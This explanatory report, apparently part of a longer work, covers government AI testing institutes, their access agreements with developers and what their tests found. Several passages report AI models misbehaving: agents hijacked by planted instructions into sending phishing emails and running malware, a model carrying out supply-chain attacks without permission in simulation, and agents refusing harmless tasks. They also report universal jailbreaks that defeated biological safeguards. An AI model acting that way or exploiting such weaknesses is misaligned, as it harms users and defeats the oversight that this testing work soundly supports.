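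The Australian government announced its institute later, in November 2025, and planned for it to start work early in 2026. The institute's tasks included testing new AI systems and advising ministers and existing regulators on gaps in the law. For example, a tester who finds a fault in a medical product could pass the evidence to a regulator that already has power over the product.

These institutes cannot all repeat the same expensive tests, so governments created the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share the work. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,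 with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

The network's new name describes a scientific purpose. Its members compare methods, run joint exercises and try to agree on what makes a test result trustworthy. The network has published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement, available from NIST. It cannot compel a developer to provide a model or a member to share a result. It may still help smaller institutes considerably, because an institute without access to an unreleased model can use what the others have learned about testing.

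### Are the institutes independent?

Critics doubt that government testing institutes can deliver unwelcome findings. A developer embarrassed by an institute may provide its next model late or not at all. Ministers control the institute's budget and can close it if no statute protects it. Its specialists come from a small group of companies and non-profits and may hope to return to them. An institute afraid of losing access to models would favour developers, while one afraid of ministers would favour whatever the government wanted at the time.

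On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, he wrote that advanced AI raised new national security considerations that called for coordinated action across agencies. A week later, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story.

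The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a reasonable reason to withhold some results, since a detailed account of which model finds which kind of flaw could guide an attacker. It is a weaker reason to withhold everything, because an institute can publish its methods and broad conclusions without the dangerous details.

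Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal in response that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". The order did divide the work among agencies. It assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials believed that this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, likewise judged that the order largely extended existing industry practice to more agencies.

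Moving testing to an intelligence agency affects what the public learns, even if nobody intends to hide a bad result. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified and it can publish them, whereas the NSA's are classified from the start. DiMolfetta reported that in August the NSA's deputy director would not identify the companies taking part in the voluntary programme.

Criticism of the pause came from within the president's own party as well as from his opponents. In a letter dated 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement, but he argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure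 models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) was much harsher, arguing that the administration had gutted agencies and was open to outside interests, which undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI at all.

AP wrote in November that the institute had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad. NIST's list and website show several publications after the reported instruction:

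- an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which CAISI completed on 8 July, as NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) records
- an account of joint work with UK AISI
- an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August
- the October guidance on AI agents that escape control
- a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which CAISSI opened for public comment on 24 November.

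The restriction appears to be selective. Two of the five items concern open-weight Chinese models, and two more give advice on method and practice. None of those four describes what an unreleased American model can do. But the institute had never published most of its work on such models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and NIST's list contains only a handful of reports on named models. The June instruction therefore seems to have further limited what was already limited publication.

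Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a 12 October report by The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the institute, which would put the invitation before the pause. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

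AP reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Critics told AP that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring more prominence and money to the institute, which has a budget of $10 million and no permanent director.

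The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI, and it neither confirmed nor denied the alleged reporting line. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. The news reports all rely on unnamed sources, but they come from three organisations and agree on the direction of change. The October explanation also came from inside the White House.

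None of the reports shows that anyone altered a test result, but officials could reportedly restrict publication and change the chain of command without asking Congress. Staff now report to an acting director who also runs NIST and, above him, to the commerce secretary. Two White House officials also help manage them. An informal reporting line is particularly hard to check because it leaves fewer records of who asked for what.

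There is less evidence that companies control the institute. OpenAI called for a stronger, better-resourced CAISI in the week before the Journal's story, and Budd described the institute as a trusted resource for leading developers. The published accounts suggest that the pressure for silence in June came from the government. This doesn't rule out industry influence, since a company may well prefer a friendly institute, with expert staff and no power to punish it, to a regulator. But that would be a preference for the institute's existing design and would not explain the pause.

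The shared pool of staff is also harder to judge than critics suggest, because people who have built frontier models know where to look for faults. A testing institute that refused to hire them would be easier to mislead. Burns's four days in charge show a different weakness, which is that when few people are qualified to lead such a body, losing one can leave it without a permanent head for months.

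An institute would depend less on ministers if it had a founding statute, a budget set for several years, a fixed term for its director and a duty to publish at least a summary of each evaluation. South Korea has such a statute, and Britain has promised one. These protections would do little to reduce an institute's dependence on companies for access.

For now, outsiders in the United States must rely on general transparency law, which has produced little. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that Cairncross's office had still declined to produce key documents.

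## Agreements that give government testers access to models

Government testing institutes generally cannot require developers to share unreleased models, so they negotiate access agreements with them. These agreements are usually memorandums of understanding, which record what both parties intend to do but create no legally enforceable obligations.

A contract to buy AI services gives a government more power over a company than a voluntary agreement does. The government pays, the supplier must deliver a working product, and either can sue if the other breaks the contract. The UK government kept buying separate from testing in its *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* of July 2025. The memorandum is voluntary and "not legally binding", and it leaves later purchasing decisions open. It therefore doesn't guarantee OpenAI any government business or let ministers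 force the company to keep sharing information.

Companies' public safety promises are looser than access agreements because they seldom specify which officials will examine which model. Sixteen companies had made such promises by August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American access agreements. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* described the agreements as going deeper than the promises because they let the government review the models.

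A legal duty applies even to companies that do not want to take part. California was considering a safety bill, SB 1047, that same month. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* noted that companies would face penalties for violating the bill but none for breaking a voluntary memorandum. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which the site interpreted as a criticism of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

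### The American agreements

The 2024 memoranda gave the American institute access to "major new models" from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies and the institute also agreed to study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

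Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated theirs. A spokesperson told Axios that the older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the new terms reflected the commerce secretary's instructions and America's AI Action Plan.

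Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the old or new agreements, so outsiders can compare only the announcements. NIST's 2024 announcement discussed safety risks and cooperation with the British institute. Its 2026 announcement discussed national security and international AI competition, and did not mention the British institute. This omission doesn't prove that the agreements dropped the British role. Whittaker recounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that both companies had reported work with both institutes as recently as October 2025.

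NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations covers work done before the three newest agreements could have had much effect. NIST did not break the figure down by company or model, and several evaluations may concern the same model. The agreements provide for tests both before and after release, and NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release, though it confirmed that some of the models were still unreleased. The figure does show that testing had become routine at CAISI.

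Meta was missing from the list of signatories. In late June 2026 the White House was still urging it to submit its models for review, although OpenAI, Google and others were already doing so, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026).

### The British memoranda

The British government publishes its memoranda with developers, but they cover much more than testing. The one with OpenAI also covers data centres and the use of AI in public services. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called its tasks "positive-sounding, but ultimately vague", and the criticism fits the section on AI security, in which the two sides agree to improve their understanding of capabilities and risks. The work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI, joint safety research and the development of safeguards. The section sets no testing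 period and does not commit OpenAI to provide any particular model.

TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China* reported that OpenAI was giving the institute its frontier models for safety evaluations before it signed the memorandum. The memorandum therefore added a political commitment to an existing practice, and the practical terms of that access must be set elsewhere.

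Google DeepMind's memorandum followed in December 2025. The company's head, Demis Hassabis, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, signed it for 36 months, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025). Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation* noted that this memorandum isn't legally binding either. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, the company undertakes to share more technical information with UK AISI, including on signs that AI progress is accelerating, economic effects and new security risks. A government could use such information to plan ahead even without testing the model concerned.

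Google DeepMind also signed a separate memorandum with the institute on basic safety and security research, which the company announced in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). According to Endigest, a service that summarises company posts automatically, the terms include joint publications and shared access to Google DeepMind's own models and data. One research subject is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

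Britain has published documents that ministers signed, but the OpenAI text contains little about how a test works. The United States has published only press releases, though NIST's are more specific about access before release and about models with weakened safeguards.

### One test from first notice to later checks

Suppose an American developer plans to release a new model in five weeks. It first tells the institute that a model is coming and roughly what it can do. They then agree on which dangers to test for, which version the institute will receive, and which staff may use it. The testers need early notice because they can't design a good hacking test without knowing, for example, whether the model will be able to run programs.

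The developer then gives the testers access. The model usually stays on the company's computers, and the testers send it questions through an interface, with higher usage limits than ordinary customers have. The developer may provide one version with the planned safeguards and another without them. If the developer keeps training the model after that, the test results apply to an earlier version than the one the public will get, and someone has to check whether the difference matters.

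Testing starts with automated exercises, and specialists then examine any results that look worrying. In the United States, CAISI can bring in experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government officials who work on AI and national security. For example, a CAISI engineer may recognise that a model's answer about a pathogen is plausible, but a government biologist is better placed to judge whether the method would work.

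The institute reports its findings to the developer, ideally with enough detail for engineers to reproduce them. If testers have found a phrase that gets past a filter, the developer can change the filter and ask them to test it again, perhaps within days. A dangerous ability is much harder to remove because it may draw on the same knowledge as a useful one. For example, the knowledge that lets a model find flaws in a bank's software also lets it repair them. The developer may instead add safeguards, limit the model to selected customers or postpone the launch.

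The developer decides whether to fix the faults that government testers report, and NIST describes the result of its agreements as "voluntary product improvements". The developer can release a model with a known fault, and the public may never learn that the testers had reported it.

Checks after release matter because the product keeps changing. Users discover new ways round the safeguards, and the company may connect the model to tools the original test did not include or loosen a filter that annoyed customers. The American agreements have covered access after release since 2024, so the institute can repeat its tests on the version people are using.

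### The terms that decide what a test can show

If testers find no dangerous hacking ability in four days of automated exercises, they have shown little more than that the model failed the tasks they had ready. The same finding would be far more reassuring after five weeks in which expert attackers built tools around the model. Any honest summary of a test should therefore state how much time the testers were given. The published American and British material does not appear to guarantee a minimum testing time.

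The version of the model that testers receive matters just as much. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is a strength of the American arrangement, but "frequently" means that developers sometimes do not, and outsiders can't tell which of the 40 evaluations used only the public version.

Testers learn even more from full access to the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that it detected the test, or that it planned to break a rule and then decided against it. The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. An institute with the weights on its own machines could alter the model and run as many tests as it liked without the company watching.

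A government tester that held a copy of a model's weights would also give thieves another target. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from taking their models (reported in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A company can reasonably refuse to hand over its weights because of this added risk, while still letting testers examine them on its premises.

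To find out whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, officials may have to ask about classified details, which they can't send to a company's ordinary servers. The solution is to run the model on computers approved for secret work. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such testing. When testing is classified, the developer's engineers who lack security clearance may hear that a problem exists without learning enough to fix it.

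Both the developer's designs and the institute's test questions have to stay confidential, and software may eventually help protect them. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for organisations to compute together without giving each other access to their systems. In principle, such tools could let an institute run private questions on a private model so that each side sees only the score.

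Control over publication determines who benefits from the tests besides the institute and the developer. If the developer can block reports, the public will mostly read about tests that went well, but the developer may share less if the institute can publish freely. A middle course would let the developer correct errors and remove dangerous details within a fixed time, but not suppress the main result. The published material does not show whether the American or British agreements work this way.

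| Term | What the governments or companies have made public | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | American testers get access before and after release | Length of notice and minimum testing time |
| Safeguards | Developers often give CAISI versions with fewer or none | Whether any developer has agreed always to do so |
| Reasoning and weights | Google DeepMind and UK AISI study models' reasoning together | What testers can inspect before a release |
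| Classified testing | The May 2026 American agreements allow for it | Which models go through it and what developers learn |
| Confidentiality | UK AISI uses code names and limits access to sensitive material | Which other agencies or governments may see results |
| Publication | Google DeepMind and UK AISI plan joint research papers | Who decides whether a test report appears |
| Duration | Google DeepMind's British memorandum runs for 36 months | How long the American agreements last and how a company can leave |

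Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a description of where an institute keeps a model would help a thief. Disclosing the minimum testing time and the rules on publication would not help a thief, and without those details it is hard to judge how much weight to give a favourable result. The American arrangements became even harder to follow in August 2026, when the White House finalised a separate testing framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had not released it.

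### Who tests first?

The agreements assume that the developer decides whom to invite to test its models, but in September 2026 the American government intervened in that decision. Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

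Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. It said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet, although a senior official spoke to Politico anonymously.

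That official gave two justifications. One was that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported this reason. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the first government to see it gets a chance to repair its own networks, and every additional user before those repairs are made adds some risk of a leak. This is a reasonable argument for a short head start but a weaker one for excluding a close ally altogether, because British hospitals and banks run much of the same software.

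The official also argued that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The second claim is hard to reconcile with events in 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before their release and the American institute had planned to give its feedback in collaboration with the British one. The official may have meant only the Trump administration's policy. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI worked with both institutes on safeguards in 2025, apparently without a public dispute about the order.

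Who tests first matters because developers usually don't allow much time. Executive Order 14409 provides for American access up to 30 days before a release, and if American testers used three of those weeks, the British would have nine days left. That is enough for automated exercises but not for the deeper work. A developer unwilling to delay its launch could give the British even less time, or no access until the public release. Testing at the same time, as the institutes did in 2024, avoids this problem but gives up the head start that the White House wanted.

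Accounts differ on how much choice the companies had. Politico described a request, whereas Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic. Bloomberg noted that the government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which gave it good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

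The Trump administration reversed its position within three weeks of Politico's story. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give UK AISI early access. Butcher's summary of the Telegraph story credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and lists Google DeepMind alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, so the restriction may have applied to a laboratory in the same city as the institute. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the reversal, The Straits Times reported.

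Narayan's statement on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models supports the Telegraph's account. It does not establish whether British testers have regained equal access or whether the Americans, through CAISSI and the intelligence agencies, still get access first. No government document setting out the new arrangement appears to be public.

### Can testers rely on goodwill?

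Critics of voluntary testing saw the autumn's events as confirmation that developers can refuse testers who have no right of access. A developer can decline to sign an agreement, as Meta had done as of June. One that has signed can still withhold a model without penalty, and another government can press it to do so. British MPs made much the same complaint in November.

Defenders of voluntary access argue that developers share more with testers they trust than with testers they fear. A law can require a company to provide a certain model by a certain date, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer that a filter is weak, suggest where to look or explain a strange result. Clifford had the same worry when he wrote the British plan. Whittaker notes that the institute's September 2025 update highlighted "deep system access" from developers, who had no legal duty to give it.

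Companies also have reason to watch how their test results are used. A Bloomberg report in Claims Journal raised the possibility that CAISI's wider testing would lead to new enforcement of existing laws. Developers who expected this might send lawyers to meetings that engineers now attend. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the May 2026 agreements partly because CAISI brings companies together voluntarily. His members would bear the cost of a compulsory scheme, so his support is better evidence of what companies prefer than of what makes a good test.

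Goodwill between AI companies and government testers has survived at least one company's legal dispute with another part of the government. Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department in two lawsuits over whether the department could declare it a supply-chain risk, and Bloomberg suggested the dispute might complicate any testing agreement. The company's partnership with CAISI nevertheless continued under its updated memorandum.

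The claim that companies give testers deeper access voluntarily than they would under a legal duty is still largely untested. The examples of deep access come from companies that chose to cooperate, and nobody can observe what those companies would have provided if the law had required it. Governments can also combine the two approaches. Bank supervisors have a right to inspect, but many banks also talk to them freely because they will have to deal with the same supervisors again. A law could set minimum terms, such as the notice period, the testing time and access to a version of the model without safeguards, and leave the rest to a memorandum.

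The British government's proposed powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world would give UK AISI's supporters something closer to that minimum. But if these powers had existed during the September dispute, Anthropic would have had to go against the wishes of one of the two governments.

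## What joint testing has found

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what British and American government testers had found in their products. These accounts are among the most detailed public records of what voluntary access has produced, but each company was reporting on itself. The two governments' testing institutes endorsed the accounts but added little. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' websites for details.

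### Flaws in American products

CAISI's most serious published finding concerned ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and operates software for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July 2025 and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have taken control of the computers the agent was using during a session and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in.

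The two flaws were in a product that the public was already using. CAISI first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After more work, its team built a complete attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

UK AISI tested whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model answer many requests it should refuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week.

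UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its software, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained its classifiers, which are models that screen conversations for misuse. OpenAI did not rank the flaws by severity or say how long the fixes took. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. A universal jailbreak still existed, but finding it set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found it.

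The British testers had advantages that a criminal would not have. OpenAI gave them details of the safeguards' design, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off its account bans. The number of reports therefore overstates how exposed the public was. The government also can't be credited with the whole improvement, because OpenAI ran other tests of its biological safeguards, including more than 5,000 hours of work in three campaigns. For details, OpenAI refers readers to the system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which are the safety reports it published with those models.

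CAISI and UK AISI both tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which spot and block attempts at misuse, before and after the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five examples of what they found, but doesn't give the total number of findings, severity ratings or repair times. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch for that attack alone would have left similar weaknesses in place. The company was still using a more recent jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the account.

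Anthropic also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that detects conversations about nuclear misuse. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company has deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic and that early data suggested it performed well.

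### Capabilities and safeguards over time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published much more about trends than about particular products. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and two years later they completed half. Their success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour rose from under 5 per cent to over 40 per cent.

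The biology results come closer to measuring danger, because some of them involve people. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with a group with only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect was large but its size was uncertain. Writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out. The institute checked selected AI-written procedures in a real laboratory and reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but gave no figures for them.

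All these capability levels are now out of date. In 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2026 its publications index, *Updates on AISI's work*, recorded that the doubling had become faster. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

The AI Security Institute's safeguard results are more mixed. It timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours. This is real progress, but the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

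Progress also depended heavily on the company and the subject. Some recent systems failed against simple, widely known tricks, and most were easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably better defended. In data from a public attack competition, general capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concluded that a developer's effort mattered most.

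The seven-hour figure comes from one expert team working on one system. Automation may also soon make hours of human work a poor measure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

UK AISI also tests how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. In November 2025 it published findings on three Anthropic models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that it examined before release. In September 2026 it reported on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission more often than the company's earlier models.

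### How much results vary

If two institutes test the same model and get different scores, a government needs to know whether the model or the testing method is responsible. The international network of institutes has run joint exercises on this problem. The 2026 study *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found three published exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and none after that. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise.

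The first exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Korea AISI's summary says it proved that multilingual testing was feasible and that the institutes needed to align their methods. The second exercise extended the work to ten languages, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports it in full. Korea AISI lists the main problems in the second exercise as imperfect translation, subjective grading and the limits of automatic scoring.

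The third exercise tested agents. In one half, led by Singapore, the institutes gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. For example, an agent might be asked to post a set of messages, one of which contained a password. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a pass rate of about 40 per cent in English. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other, whereas models in the earlier exercise on conversation had reached about 99 per cent.

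Those low pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list refusing a harmless task and being unable to operate the software among the ways to fail, so the low rates do not mean that the agents did something dangerous most of the time.

The institutes also compared human graders with two AI models that graded the same transcripts. The AI graders disagreed with the humans in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, and in up to 41 per cent for one language. They were usually more lenient. In one task the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI graders classified the request as harmless. An institute that relied on automatic grading would therefore often publish a more reassuring result than one that used human graders.

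In the other half of the exercise, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges. They began with the same settings and then changed one at a time. Seah and colleagues found that the choice of challenges mattered most:

- The stronger model solved about 68 per cent of one set and 11 per cent of the other.
- On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model solved 39 of them on some attempts but not on others, and the second model did so on 45. A tester who tried each task once could easily have got a different score.
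- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier set by about 39 per cent.
- Faults in the test computers affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed.

The full report attributes the sensitivity to temperature to Model E, but UK AISI's web summary attributes it to Model F. Because the testers deliberately changed the settings, the exercise mostly measured the effect of method. It gives less evidence of how far two institutes would disagree when following identical instructions. Outside this exercise, CAISI's scores on a popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', which CAISI (2026) put down to likely differences in instructions, supporting software and the amount of text each model could process.

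Some institutes have continued testing in smaller groups or alone. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested whether agents leaked data during 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee. South Korea's science ministry evaluated a model from the Korean company Kakao. MLex (2025) reported that the model scored higher on several safety tests than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3. The Llama and Mistral models came out in 2024, so the comparison does not show how Kakao's model ranks against current ones.

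### Chinese models

CAISI's fullest public reports concern Chinese models. Most were open-weight, so the developer could not limit the testing time or influence the report.

| Model and date of report | What the testers measured | Main capability result |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, against four American models | The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks |
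| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics and censorship | Behind leading American models on hacking and software, level with them on some mathematics |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | Writing attack code and attacking a simulated network | Reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

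The first DeepSeek report also covered security. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment.

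Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results proved that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The software developer Eric Hartford accused CAISI of working to an agenda. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objected that CAISI had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, which also tend to have fewer safeguards than closed ones. He also complained that outsiders could not reproduce its private benchmarks, and that it had tested for Chinese political bias but not American bias.

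The first objection is partly right. CAISI did include one open-weight American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but with only one it is hard to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open. The objection about political bias is stronger, and CAISI has not answered it in its later work. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI again scored models only on Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of them in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. These figures are useful, but they do not measure bias in general.

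Keeping a benchmark private stops developers from training their models on it, but it also stops outsiders from checking it. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, for example, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier when tested on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish. On CAISI's list, which included two private benchmarks, it looked about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its list before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

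To turn many scores into a number of months, CAISI uses a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before.

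That average covers large differences between fields. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics contest, against 100 for GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating programs between computer languages, it scored 44 per cent, against 78 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI looked only at hacking, and its index puts DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, just four to seven months behind closed models. The two institutes measured different abilities, so their results do not necessarily conflict, but any estimate of how far China is behind depends on the choice of tests.

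In 2025 CAISI found that one American model did similar work for 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Although Lutnick's language was plainly political, the 2026 result is some evidence that the testers did not simply supply the results he wanted.

Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot had not yet published the model's weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a few hacking tests. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser's software, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, while the best American models reached it in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company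 network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two strongest models completed it in six and seven.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of skill but a poor guide to what a criminal could get from each model, since a weaker model that helps may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses.

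### Fixes, safety and release decisions

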